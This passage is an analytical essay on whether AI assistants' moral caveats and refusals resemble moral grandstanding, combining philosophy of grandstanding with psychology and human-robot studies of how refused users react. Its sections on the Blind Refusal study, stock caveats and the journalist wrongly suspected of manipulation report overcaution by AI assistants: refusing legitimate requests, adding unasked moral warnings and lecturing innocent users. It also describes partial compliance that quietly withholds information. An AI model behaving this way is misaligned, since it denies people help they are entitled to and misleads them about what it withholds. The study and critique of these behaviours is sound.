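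Flowerree and Satta recommend that listeners, by default, avoid concluding that someone is grandstanding and respond to the reasons the person gives. They allow exceptions when the listener has better evidence. The strongest evidence comes from knowing the speaker well, and blatant hypocrisy may sometimes be enough. Belonging to the same political group as the speaker helps less than one might expect.

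A critic discussing Tosi and Warmke's 2020 book on grandstanding in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worried that readers who learn the concept can use it as a "ready-made cynical lens" on any moral claim they would prefer not to hear. The critic also doubted that grandstanding causes the polarization and cruelty that the book attributes to it, since sincere anger could produce the same behavior. Tosi and Warmke anticipated part of this criticism in *Moralising to Impress*, where they advise readers to examine their own motives and call it "the wrong response" to go looking for grandstanders online. How often a private suspicion is justified remains in dispute. Flowerree and Satta seem to have the stronger argument about strangers, because strangers lack most of the contextual clues that Tosi and Warmke describe.

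Other philosophers accept that people advertise their virtue but deny that there is much wrong with it. The everyday term for roughly this behavior is virtue signalling, which Neil Levy and Evan Westra have defended as a support to public moral discussion. When people publicly commit themselves to a norm, others learn that it has support, which gives them some reason to take it seriously. *What's wrong with virtue signaling?*, a rebuttal to both, attributes this benefit to the more general practice of norm signalling, or letting others know which norms one supports. A person can do that without trying to look good. The paper argues that the wish to look good makes matters worse, because it undermines the evidence people usually get from one another's testimony.

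The defense of virtue signalling applies better to people than to assistants. If fifty colleagues separately decide that a joke was cruel and say so, each adds a little evidence that it was. When one model attaches the same caveat to fifty conversations, the repetition adds no evidence, because every caveat comes from the same training. Users can still learn an unfamiliar norm from a caveat, such as a rule of consent in medical research, but most have already heard that they should be honest.

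### Asking people about their motives

Motives are hard to observe, but researchers can ask people about them. In *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, Grubbs, Warmke, Tosi and colleagues (2019) built a questionnaire about the motive to grandstand. They divided this motive into two kinds, following research on how people gain status. Someone who seeks prestige wants others to admire their moral views, while someone who seeks dominance wants to use those views to shame or silence opponents.

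The team ran six studies in the United States. Two used undergraduates, about 360 in each. Two surveyed adults whose makeup matched the national population, 1,063 in one and 2,000 in the other. The last two followed people over time. One surveyed 499 online workers, 296 of whom answered again after a month, and the other surveyed 2,519 adults through the polling firm YouGov, 1,776 of whom answered again after a week. Across the studies, people with stronger grandstanding motives had more of the personality traits that go with seeking status, and they reported more moral and political conflict in their daily lives. Tosi and Warmke have since written that their research suggests grandstanding is fairly common, and about equally common on the left and the right.

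These are associations, so the motive may not cause the conflict. Quarrelsome people may both want to win moral arguments and get into more of them. The theory also allows that people can grandstand without realizing it, and self-reports can't detect this. Grubbs and his co-authors measured a person's general inclination to grandstand, so a high score would not show that any particular remark was grandstanding.

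Giving an assistant the same questionnaire would tell us very little, because its answers would use whatever wording its training had favored. Models also give unreliable accounts of their own refusals.

### Does an assistant want recognition?

The best reason to think an assistant has something like a recognition desire is that its training rewards replies that seem harmless. If moral talk makes a reply seem harmless, training favors it for the good impression it makes, much as a recognition desire leads a person to say things that make a good impression. Tosi and Warmke allow for desires below awareness, so the lack of a conscious wish in the model wouldn't rule one out.

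A trait can be selected for its effect without any desire for that effect. Bright flowers are common because they attract bees and so leave more seed, though flowers have no desires. Similarly, a model may add a line about honesty because similar lines scored well in training, without anything inside it that tracks what the user thinks of its character.

A version of the disappointment test might separate these possibilities. Researchers could tell a model that only a computer program will read its reply, or that the reader thinks less of assistants that moralize, and see whether its moral talk changes. If it stayed the same, habit would be the better explanation. If it faded when it could impress nobody and returned when it could impress someone, something closer to a recognition desire would become more plausible. Even then, the model might only have learned that different readers expect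 different styles.

One of Tosi and Warmke's marginal cases is a better match. They imagine a newcomer to public debate who watches grandstanders, takes their manner for the ideal form of moral talk, and copies it in good faith. She doesn't want recognition, but they are willing to call what she does an atypical kind of grandstanding. The human writing that a language model learns from surely includes a good deal of moral showing off, so the model could likewise pick up the manner without the motive. The comparison isn't perfect, because "good faith" implies that she believes what she says, and it is unclear whether a model believes anything in that sense.

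### Who is the audience in a private chat?

Grandstanding also has to be a contribution to public moral discourse. Tosi and Warmke distinguish public from private talk by its purpose, though they don't claim the line is sharp. Public talk is meant to bring a moral matter to wide attention, while private talk is usually meant only for the people present. By that standard, a chat between one user and an assistant is private, so it doesn't meet this condition.

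The assistant's output as a whole is less clearly private than a single conversation. Once trained, a model gives similar replies to a great many people, so a stock sentence about respect may reach as many readers as a newspaper editorial, although each reader sees it alone. Whether that makes the sentence public depends on whether anyone intended to spread the message. A company that wrote a principle instructing its model to correct users' harmful assumptions had at least some such intention.

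An assistant's wording has audiences besides the user. In training, raters or a judging model decided which wording was better. Journalists, regulators and other critics of the company may later see a screenshot. Flowerree and Satta use the term "context collapse" for what happens on social media when one post reaches several audiences at once, so that words suited to friends puzzle or annoy everyone else. Something similar can happen when training shapes an assistant's wording to satisfy people looking for signs of harm, and an ordinary user then reads it.

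The promise of "safe, non-actionable help" in GPT-5.2's answer about archery has no obvious use to an archer, but it would reassure someone checking whether the assistant helps people aim weapons. That purpose is more defensive than boastful. In a footnote to the 2021 article, Tosi and Warmke call it a tricky case when people use moral talk only to escape scrutiny. They say such talk probably counts as grandstanding if the speaker also has a strong enough recognition desire. If not, they suggest treating it as either an untypical case or a separate phenomenon, which they call "posturing". That term fits the archery reply better than "grandstanding" does, though the reply may not need a label.

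### The company as the grandstander

An assistant may have no reputation that it cares about, but its developer does, and the developer also plays a large part in the assistant's moralizing. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, locates many of the company's own moral judgments in the principles, prompts, labels and thresholds it chooses before a conversation begins. When the assistant tells a user that a request is inappropriate, it does so partly because of choices that people at the company made.

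The people who shape an assistant's behavior can have a recognition desire in the ordinary sense. Tosi and Warmke's definition of grandstanding covers someone who wants credit for her group, so it also covers an employee who wants the public to see her employer as the responsible one. Suppose a manager asks that the assistant give a moral reason when it refuses, mainly because this will look good in the press. She would be disappointed if no one was impressed, and her audience is the public. She would be grandstanding through the assistant.

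It is much harder to show that this has happened. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers gave a different reason for wanting explained refusals: they were more transparent and more useful than evasive ones. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.3 Instant partly on the ground that it moralized less, which would be strange if the company expected credit for moralizing. But a company can also seek approval by showing restraint, since a relaxed answer may please subscribers just as a stern refusal may please regulators. We can't tell from public statements which of these motives mattered most. Instructions to raters and internal discussions of tone would be better evidence.

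Whatever the motive, moral wording is a weak signal of a company's good intentions, because a careless developer can add a sentence about harm as easily as a careful one can. Holding back a profitable product because of a safety problem would be stronger evidence, since it costs the company money. Users can therefore reasonably discount an assistant's moral talk as evidence of the company's intentions, even if they are wrong to think it is there for public relations. Flowerree and Satta's advice to be charitable doesn't clearly extend to companies. They wrote mainly about exchanges between individuals, and they set aside politicians and preachers because messaging is so central to their work that it raises further complications.

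### Does the moral talk follow from moral judgment?

A sincere grandstander may be vain and still have good judgment, and the same could be true of an assistant. If its moral remarks reflected a sound assessment of the user's situation, an irritated user would have reason to listen. In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argued in the journal *Nature* that existing tests can't establish that an assistant's remarks reflect such judgment. One of the researchers, the philosopher Joshua May, told his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026), that moral performance means producing morally appropriate answers, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations, and that it is possible to perform well without understanding.

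A model has read an enormous amount of moral argument, so it may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the "facsimile problem." May and his co-authors propose new questions that models can't have met in training, including one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. They would also change one detail of a case at a time. A competent model should find lying to a spouse more acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, but its answer shouldn't depend on whether the day is Monday or Tuesday. But the *Nature* paper cites research in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or open-ended.

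May doesn't think current AI systems are morally competent, though he says future ones might be. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a stricter standard, which also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. If a model has no motives, it can be neither vain nor virtuous. Someone who defends an assistant against the charge of showing off by saying that it doesn't want anything therefore also gives up the claim that it cares about the user.

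Tests that examine more than whether a model's answers are acceptable have had mixed results. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, found that models did better than non-experts on standard moral scenarios, but several did worse than people when the morally relevant facts were placed among irrelevant details. Real requests resemble the second kind of case, because users rarely point out which details matter. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, argues that tests measure which values a model favors but mostly neglect whether it can work out what those values require in practice. An unnecessary caveat often reflects a failure to do this, since it may invoke a value, such as honesty, that matters in general but has nothing to do with the question.

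### Rules that don't deserve obedience

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) examined one such practical judgment on a large scale, testing whether models can tell a rule that deserves obedience from one that doesn't. They use "blind refusal" to mean declining to help someone break a rule without regard to whether the rule is defensible.

They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,290 requests, each from a user who wants help getting around a rule. In the control cases the rule is just and fairly applied, so a competent model should decline. In the rest, something defeats the rule:

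- The body that made it has no legitimate authority, or has exceeded it.
- Its content is unjust, arbitrary or obsolete.
- Someone is applying it unfairly, for example retroactively or without any right of appeal.
- The rule is sound, but this user has a compelling reason to break it.

The rules come from 19 kinds of authority, including national governments, employers, landlords and families. In one case, a journalist wants to get around an authoritarian state's censorship. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule or where the user's plan involved a separate wrong, such as forgery. Eighteen model configurations from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4, then answered. GPT-5.4 classified the replies without being told which model had written them.

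The models gave usable help in 24.6 percent of cases with a defeated rule and in 4.2 percent of control cases. The other 75.4 percent of replies to defeated rules included flat refusals and sympathetic or informative replies that did not enable the user to do what they had asked about. Danger explains only part of this, because the models still declined 59.6 percent of the time when the researchers excluded requests that needed hazardous knowledge, such as how to bypass a security system.

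Some models helped much more often than others, but they were not necessarily better at telling bad rules from good ones. Grok 4 helped users get around 58 percent of defeated rules, but also 33.5 percent of the rules that deserved obedience. The GPT-5.4 models helped with between 7.7 and 10.8 percent of defeated rules, and extra reasoning did not improve this. Claude and Gemini did best at considering whether a rule was legitimate, but no model often helped against bad rules while rarely helping against good ones.

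The finding most relevant to moral talk is how often the models' refusals seriously considered whether a rule deserved obedience. GPT-5.4 judged that 57.5 percent of all replies to defeated rules did so, as did 56.5 percent of the refusals among them. Both figures are probably too high. Two human reviewers checked 200 classifications and agreed closely with GPT-5.4 about whether a reply helped, but found that it identified this kind of reasoning too readily. It was far more reliable when it found none, so the conclusion that many refusals ignore the question altogether is better supported than the exact share that address it.

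Pattison and colleagues conclude that models can often recognize a bad rule, but that this recognition doesn't determine whether they help. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because models were about six times as likely to help against a defeated rule as against a sound one. A person can also think a rule unjust and still decline to help someone break it, particularly after hearing only one side of the story. The researchers tried to exclude such doubts by writing clear cases, but an assistant dealing with real people can't assume that every account is complete. GPT-5.4 labeled about 70 percent of the replies that didn't help as citing some harm apart from breaking the rule, though the researchers suspect that it applied this label too often.

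Still, the study shows that an assistant's moral talk can fail to match what it does. A tenant asks for help getting around an absurd rule. The assistant agrees that the rule is unfair, discusses why, and then declines to help. Since the discussion didn't change the outcome, the tenant may well wonder what it was for, and an obvious guess is that it was meant to make the assistant look thoughtful.

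### Perceived grandstanding

That guess may be wrong about the assistant's motive but still accurately describe how the reply came across. The tenant is in much the same position as Jim with Dan's post. They can see the words but not the training that produced them, so they infer a motive that would explain the same words from a person. Flowerree and Satta's exceptions don't apply, because nobody has known an assistant since childhood or watched how it behaves when it thinks no one is looking.

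Perceived grandstanding is the user's belief that a reply is meant to make the assistant, or the company behind it, look morally good. Users can believe this when no one is grandstanding, and a company could grandstand through its assistant without any user noticing. Perceived grandstanding is also a more specific complaint than feeling judged. A user may feel judged by an assistant that seems sincere, or may find a company's moral language self-serving without taking it personally. Researchers can study these reactions by asking users about them, without first settling whether a language model has desires.

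The perception of grandstanding also doesn't show that the moral point was mistaken. The person haggling over a used car may be about to lie to the seller, even if they take the chatbot's closing line about honesty as self-congratulation.

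## Why might the person refused hear sanctimony where an onlooker sees virtue?

A moral refusal can impress an onlooker and offend the person refused. One likely reason is that if the assistant is right to object, the user was wrong to ask, whereas an onlooker can agree with the objection without admitting any fault. Psychologists have tested this idea mainly on people's reactions to other people, with mixed results. A few researchers have tried something similar with robots.

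### People who had already gone along

Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, ran four experiments about people who refuse on principle to do something that others in their position have done. In three of the experiments, participants played detective in a burglary case, read about three suspects and chose the most likely culprit. The descriptions pointed to the only black suspect, and most participants chose him. They then read a form supposedly filled in by another participant, who had either chosen the same suspect or refused to choose because "this task is obviously biased".

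Two of the burglary experiments also included onlookers, who rated the same forms without first making a choice themselves. A third experiment with onlookers had participants give a speech against their own views and then judge someone who had refused to. The table shows whom each group preferred, using figures from Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a blog post that rechecks the paper's statistics. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real difference, and psychologists usually want it below .05.

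| Task | People analyzed | Those who had done the task | Onlookers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech against one's own views | 60 | Preferred the person who complied (p = .02) | Preferred the person who refused (p = .03) |
| Burglary | 49 | Leaned toward the person who complied (p = .10) | Leaned toward the person who refused (p = .21) |
| Burglary, men only | 117 | Preferred the person who complied (p = .02) | No clear preference (p = .33) |

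The two groups' preferences differed significantly in all three experiments. But the evidence is stronger for resentment among people who had done the task than for admiration among onlookers, which was significant only in the speech experiment. Perhaps onlookers lack a reason to dislike a person who refuses, more than they admire them.

Monin and colleagues think the reason is an implied reproach. In the men-only experiment, participants who had accused the black suspect expected the person who refused to dislike them, and this expectation statistically accounted for their own dislike. In the fourth experiment, the researchers tried to make the reproach hurt less. Reinhart (2017), in *Resenting moral rebels*, explains that after choosing a suspect, some participants wrote about a time when they had shown a quality or value that mattered to them, while others listed what they had eaten in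 the past two days. Those who wrote about food disliked the person who refused, but those who wrote about a quality or value did not.

The evidence for this last result is weak. A 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies reran the fourth experiment online with 75 people, and the three groups did not differ significantly (p = .147). Participants liked the person who refused less than the one who complied, with average scores of 0.27 and 0.98, but that difference was not significant either. Monin objected that the new version had replaced an eight-minute essay in the laboratory with a short online question. *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in FORRT's replication atlas, lists this attempt and a second one, both as failures. Replication Index notes that the p-values in the original paper are suspiciously close together, which can happen when researchers keep only the analyses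 that give significant results. The effect may well be real, but it is probably smaller than the original paper suggests.

The reversal was clearer in a later experiment. In *When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?*, Bolderdijk, Brouwer and Cornelissen (2018) analyzed data from 214 people they had recruited through Facebook. Everyone read about grocery stores that sell food without packaging. Half then considered whether they would sign a petition for more such stores, which meant entering personal details and sharing the link with friends, and most said no. Everyone then read a post by Tim, a fictitious student who had signed. In one version he had signed for the environment, and in the other to save money.

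People who had never heard of the petition rated Tim 5.65 on a seven-point scale when he signed it for the environment and 4.98 when he signed it to save money. People who had declined to sign rated him lower when his motive was environmental, at 4.41 compared with 5.08. His environmental motive also made them less satisfied with themselves (4.92 compared with 5.55), while people who had never had the chance to sign felt about equally good about themselves either way.

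The comparison is flawed because Bolderdijk and colleagues dropped the 19 people who agreed to sign. All 19 came from the group given the chance to sign, so that group may have been left with fewer people who cared about packaging. This could explain why its members liked an environmentalist less. It explains less well why he made them feel worse about themselves, which one would expect if they heard a reproach.

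A person who asks a chatbot for something is more like the people who had declined to sign than like the onlookers, because they have already made the choice that the assistant criticizes when it refuses. If a user asks for a fake doctor's note and the assistant calls the request dishonest, the user has to reject either the remark or their own plan. A friend who sees the exchange later doesn't have to reject either. This is an inference, because neither team studied chatbots.

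The same inference applies to the people who rate replies for training. A rater who compares two replies to someone else's prompt is an onlooker, and even one who wrote the prompt as part of the job has little at stake in the answer. Such raters might approve of a moral explanation that they would resent if they had needed the help. Even careful ratings could then mislead developers about how users react to these explanations.

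### A reproach that nobody has spoken

People can feel criticized by a refusal even when the person refusing criticizes no one. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) studied how meat-eaters see vegetarians. The title is their term for putting down people whose conduct is morally motivated. Their explanation starts from the fact that a moral reason applies to everyone. Someone who avoids meat because they think killing animals is wrong implies that the others at the table are doing wrong, while someone who just dislikes the taste does not.

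In their first study, 47 meat-eating undergraduates rated the morality of various people on a scale from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3 (extremely moral). The students gave vegetarians 0.53 and non-vegetarians 0.21, a small difference of 0.32. When they guessed how vegetarians would rate the same two groups, the difference grew to 2.89, about nine times as large. They rated themselves at 1.60 but thought that a vegetarian who saw what they ate would give them −0.47.

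The students also wrote down three words that came to mind about vegetarians, and 47 percent gave at least one negative word. Most of the negative words were about character, such as "self-righteous" and "preachy", the same complaint that users make about chatbots. Hardly any were about looking weak or pale. One student added, "Vegetarians, eat whatever you want to eat; no one cares." The more superior a student expected vegetarians to feel toward meat-eaters, the more negative the student's words were (a correlation of −0.52).

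That correlation doesn't show which came first, since people who already dislike vegetarians may also assume that vegetarians look down on them. The second study, with 255 meat-eating undergraduates, therefore varied the order of the questions. Some students first guessed how vegetarians would judge them and then rated vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence, while the others rated vegetarians first. Thinking about the judgment first made the ratings more negative, 3.79 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, but the researchers had only prompted the students to imagine being judged, without telling them anything new about vegetarians.

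The students who imagined the judgment first were also slightly less supportive of eating meat (4.92 against 5.15), though the difference was only marginally significant. Minson and Monin had not predicted this, and within each group the students most critical of vegetarians tended to be the most supportive of eating meat. One explanation they offer is that criticizing vegetarians had already relieved the threat, so these students had less need to defend their diet. If so, people can criticize the person who makes them uncomfortable and still move slightly toward that person's view. A user's irritation with a preachy reply would then be only weak evidence that they had rejected its point.

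The vegetarians in these studies said nothing, so people had to imagine their disapproval. Users of assistants often don't have to imagine it, since most of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected called the request or its purpose wrong. But the vegetarian studies also suggest that a developer can't remove the reproach just by deleting the sentence that states it, because someone who half suspects that their request was shabby may hear disapproval even in a bare "I can't help with that."

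The reason given for a refusal probably matters too. Bolderdijk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which meat-eaters put down a vegetarian more when he refused meat for the sake of animals than when he disliked the taste. Similarly, an assistant can refuse on ethical grounds or because it is unable to help. "I don't have enough information" resembles disliking the taste, because it doesn't comment on the user's conduct. The comparison is rough, since an assistant that falsely claims it can't help is also misleading the user.

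An innocent user is in a different position from these participants. The meat-eaters did eat meat, and the detectives had accused the black suspect. The journalist Grush had done nothing comparable when he asked for a story about aliens and religion, yet he felt that Claude suspected him of manipulation. People dislike false accusations, and this one also interfered with his work, which is enough to explain his annoyance without a threatened conscience.

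The two kinds of annoyance might respond to different treatment. A user with a slightly guilty conscience might calm down after reassurance about their character, as participants did in the original burglary study. An innocent user would probably find the same reassurance patronizing, because it suggests that their character was in question. They want the assistant to drop the suspicion. No study described here tests this, and a model often can't tell which kind of user it has.

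### Condemnation as a claim about oneself

If a colleague condemns people who cheat on their expenses, most listeners will assume she doesn't cheat on hers. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, argue that condemning others signals one's own good behavior, and that people dislike hypocrites for sending this signal falsely. A listener who accuses someone of moral grandstanding makes a related complaint, that the speaker is using moral talk to win credit.

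The team tested the theory in five studies, which the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* summarizes for general readers. In the first, 619 people read four short stories about possible wrongdoing, including an athlete taking banned drugs and a student cheating on a chemistry exam. In some versions the main character condemned the behavior, and in others somebody else did. Participants thought better of a main character who condemned the behavior, but only if the story didn't reveal how the character behaved.

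In the second study, condemning bad behavior improved a character's reputation more than saying outright that she didn't do it, even though the second is more direct. Someone who says "I never cheat" is obviously talking about herself, but if she says "cheating is wrong," she appears to be talking about cheating and gets credit without having asked for it.

Another reason may be that condemnation carries a risk. *Being good to look good*, a study of moral character and reputation, found that people who had a strong moral identity and also cared about status were harsher about others' selfishness but no warmer about others' fairness. It suggests that condemning is the more convincing signal because the person condemned may retaliate, whereas praise carries little risk. People may send such signals without much thought. In the experiments behind *Signaling When Nobody Is Watching*, with 8,440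 participants in all, people reported more outrage at someone else's selfishness when they had no chance to show their own trustworthiness by sharing, even though the experiments were anonymous and outrage could not earn them a reputation.

An assistant that condemns a request risks almost nothing. It can't lose a friend or get punched, and if the user cancels a subscription, the loss is small and falls on the company. The assistant also gives up nothing by refusing. A clerk who won't falsify a document may anger her boss and lose her job, while a model that refuses just produces different text. If listeners give credit for moral talk partly because the speaker risks or gives up something, they have reason to give an assistant less credit. This too is an inference, since the studies tested judgments of human characters.

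Monin (2007), an earlier paper on how people compare themselves with others who behave morally, distinguishes two ways to interpret another person's good behavior. When a friend spends her evenings volunteering at a soup kitchen, we might take it as information about what is right, or as evidence that she has a stronger will than we do. An assistant's refusal can be taken only in the first way, as an opinion about right and wrong, because there is no sign that the assistant had to overcome a temptation. The user may therefore hear the judgment without finding much to respect in the assistant.

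Users might also find the assistant's good behavior less threatening, if less admirable, because it takes no willpower. A morally better neighbor's example hurts partly because we could have done the same, but a machine with no appetite, salary or family is hardly a fair comparison.

The remaining studies by Jordan and colleagues looked at hypocrites directly. Readers thought slightly worse of a character who illegally downloaded music after condemning the practice than of one who did so after claiming not to do it. They were much more forgiving of "honest" hypocrites, who condemned a behavior but admitted that they sometimes did it too, and judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Admitting to an unrelated offense of equal seriousness didn't help. So readers minded the false impression that hypocrites gave of their own behavior, and a confession helped only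 if it corrected that impression.

An assistant can't secretly download music, but it can still look hypocritical to users. Grush got his story by asking again in a new conversation, which makes the earlier objection look less like a principle. Users may also find fault with the developer. If a model refuses to reproduce a song and adds that copying cheats musicians, a user who believes the company trained it on copied songs may well call the company hypocritical.

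A charge of hypocrisy can also be self-serving. According to *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy*, people are most likely to point out someone's inconsistencies when they want to dismiss a message that threatens them. A user who complains about a chatbot's double standards may be right about them and still be using them to avoid the question of whether the chatbot's objection was sound.

### When a robot refuses

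Researchers have tested some of these ideas with machines, mostly scripted robots. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, showed 58 people videos of a robot called Pepper teaching two students to play Battleship. One student leaves the room, and the other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper replies with a tactful question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

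The viewers wanted a reply in proportion to the offense, and found the rebuke far too harsh for the hint but roughly right for the wallet. Only the rebuke for the hint clearly made them like the robot less than they had at the start. The evidence for that drop was very strong, with a Bayes factor of 96, which means the data fit a real difference 96 times better than no difference. Viewers found the tactful question about the wallet somewhat too soft but did not like the robot less for it, so Jackson and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of gentleness.

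These viewers were onlookers, yet they still disliked an excessive rebuke, so the division isn't simply between an offended user and an admiring audience. An onlooker may approve when a robot defends someone's wallet but wince when it lectures a student about a board game. Many complaints about chatbots involve requests like the one for a hint, which seemed harmless or nearly so. Even the developer's intended audience might not admire moralizing about those. Viewers also judged the requests equally wrong whichever reply Pepper gave, so the rebuke failed to persuade them in that respect.

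In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) put thirty-one participants, mostly students, in the requester's place. Each played Riley, a member of a team building an electrical circuit. While a teammate named Sam was out of the room, Riley asked a robot to do four things: hand over the code Sam needed to collect his pay, help cheat on the task, agree that Sam was unqualified, and play a harmless prank on him. The robot answered each request in four ways, so each participant rated sixteen exchanges. The table gives the average ratings on seven-point scales.

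| Robot's reply | Harshness (4 = matches the request, lower = too polite) | Appropriate | Likely to be effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemnation: "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 4.02 | 5.11 | 5.32 |
| Formal reminder, with an apology: "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 2.77 | 5.85 | 5.00 |
| Familiar teasing: "Well, aren't you trying to get us written up today?" | 3.30 | 4.62 | 4.12 |
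| Vague surprise: "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 2.89 | 4.62 | 3.65 |

Participants rated the condemnation's harshness as almost exactly what the requests deserved, which is evidence against the idea that being refused makes people hear sanctimony. Overall they preferred the formal reminder, which they rated more than a point higher for the insult and the prank, but they found the two about equally appropriate for the theft of the pay code. They also disliked the chummy and evasive replies, so a softer tone doesn't automatically make criticism from a machine more welcome.

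The result counts against a simple analogy with the burglary experiments, but less than it first seems to. Riley's requests were scripted. The participants had not wanted Sam's pay code and lost nothing when the robot withheld it, so they may have judged the replies much as onlookers would. The detectives in the burglary case had at least made a choice of their own. The formal reminder is also a moral statement, softened by "we" and an apology. Participants therefore still liked a kind of moralizing best, though recent chatbots have largely abandoned both that form and the apology.

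Both experiments used only robots, so they don't show whether people take a moral judgment differently from a machine than from a person. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) made that comparison for moral advice in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*. They recruited 555 people online to read a story about a runaway train in a mine. A repairman can let the train kill four miners or switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one. He asks his assistant, either a human or a robot, for advice, and the assistant tells him to switch the train or to leave it alone.

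Readers blamed the robot more than the human, especially when it advised leaving the train alone (5.26 against 3.39 on a ten-point scale), and they liked it somewhat less. They also thought the robot seemed less ethical and sincere, rating it 3.66 for moral trust against the human's 4.55 on a scale from 0 to 7, but they trusted the competence of both about equally overall. People can evidently think that a machine is good at its job and still doubt its standing to give moral advice. However, the readers were onlookers, and the advice concerned a terrible choice that somebody else had to make rather than criticizing anything the readers had done.

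An assistant's low perceived status may also make its objections sound sanctimonious. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016), who study moral objectors in organizations, note that people expect those with little legitimate power to comply. Mott and colleagues cite evidence that people expect to have more power over robots than over humans in the same role. A user who sees a chatbot as a tool or a junior helper may find it presumptuous when it says "that would be wrong", though they would accept the same words from a supervisor.

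A low opinion of the machine could also protect the user from feeling judged. Of the 370 people who read about the robot, 39 percent rejected the idea that a robot can deserve blame, and Starr and colleagues left them out of the analysis. These people might not take blame from a robot very seriously either. They may find a chatbot's lecture tedious, like a warning label, but not take it personally as they would a reproach from a self-righteous colleague.

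## Which styles of refusal do users prefer?

In studies of chatbot refusals, people rate a short "no" without a reason lowest. Giving a reason or an alternative helps somewhat, but people rate a vague answer that never mentions refusing higher still. In votes on real conversations, refusals on ethical grounds lose more often than refusals for lack of ability. Users may resent the moralizing, or they may simply miss the answer, since a model that refuses on ethical grounds usually could have given one.

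### A reason is better than none

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, carried out one of the earlier studies of this question. They had participants rate four styles of denial in two studies, one about models' technical limits and the other about requests that social policies restrict. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to decide whether they should leave their partner. These made-up replies illustrate the four styles:

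- Baseline: "I can't help with that."
- Factual: "I can't decide that, because I'm a language model and know almost nothing about the two of you."
- Diverting: "I can't decide that for you, but I can help you list your reasons for staying and for going."
- Opinionated: "I don't think people should leave a decision like that to a chatbot."

Participants found the baseline denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting one.

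The opinionated style comes closest to moralizing, because the model gives its own view instead of a fact about itself. In the example, the model also mildly reproaches the user for asking. The study's main findings suggest that people would rather hear an opinion than get no reason. But "I think that's a very personal decision" is also an opinion, and hardly anyone would call it a lecture, so we can't use ratings of this style to judge how people react to condemnation.

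Giving a reason for a refusal can help even if the user gets nothing else. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with prepared replies, some true and some deliberately false. For most participants, either two or four of the replies were refusals such as "I'm unable to answer that question." About half of these participants also got a reason, either that the system had found too little information or that the information conflicted.

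With two refusals in the session, giving a reason raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference small enough to be chance. Even explained refusals scored near the bottom of the scale, and giving a reason helped less when refusals were repeated. The reasons in this experiment were not about ethics, but if moral reasons follow the same pattern, a stock sentence about harm might make the first refusal in a conversation easier to accept but not the fourth.

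### One question, five possible replies

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a more detailed experiment with 480 participants in the United States. Each participant used four chatbots, one each for offensive language, dangerous topics, false information and privacy. With each chatbot, they chose two topics and saw a ready-made question on each. They were asked to imagine having a benign motive for one question and a malicious motive for the other. For example, the question "Can you share some classic jokes that stood the test of time?" could come with the motive of a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or of someone who wants to rework the jokes to offend people. Each participant saw eight exchanges, for a total of 3,840, and rated each one on seven-point scales right after seeing it.

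GPT-4o had written the replies beforehand, answering every question in five styles. For each style, the table gives sample wording from the paper and the average rating derived from the paper's regression results.

| Style | Sample wording | Satisfaction | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | "Sure! Here's one:" and then the answer | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
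| Partial compliance | "These processes typically involve several chemical reactions under varying temperature conditions" | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | "I cannot assist with that because providing such information could potentially enable harmful activities." | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | "I can't provide specifics on that topic, but I can suggest some general resources" | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
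| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Partial compliance means giving general information while leaving out actionable detail, without stating a refusal. It lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points compared with a full answer, while a direct refusal lowered it by 3.45. The most obvious reason for the smaller drop is that the user still gets some information. The user also never hears a "no", and Zheng and colleagues note that people use similar tactics with each other when a request strains the relationship. Participants rated partial compliance slightly more transparent than a refusal with a reason. But it hides that the model is withholding information, so it is open to the objection that it is dishonest.

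The choice of questions probably favored partial compliance. For questions like "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", a few general remarks give most people much of what they want. Refusing to explain vaccines also seems absurd, whatever the user's intent. The results are therefore most informative about over-refusal. Someone who asks for the exact dose of a drug would find general remarks much less useful, and might rate partial compliance closer to the other refusals.

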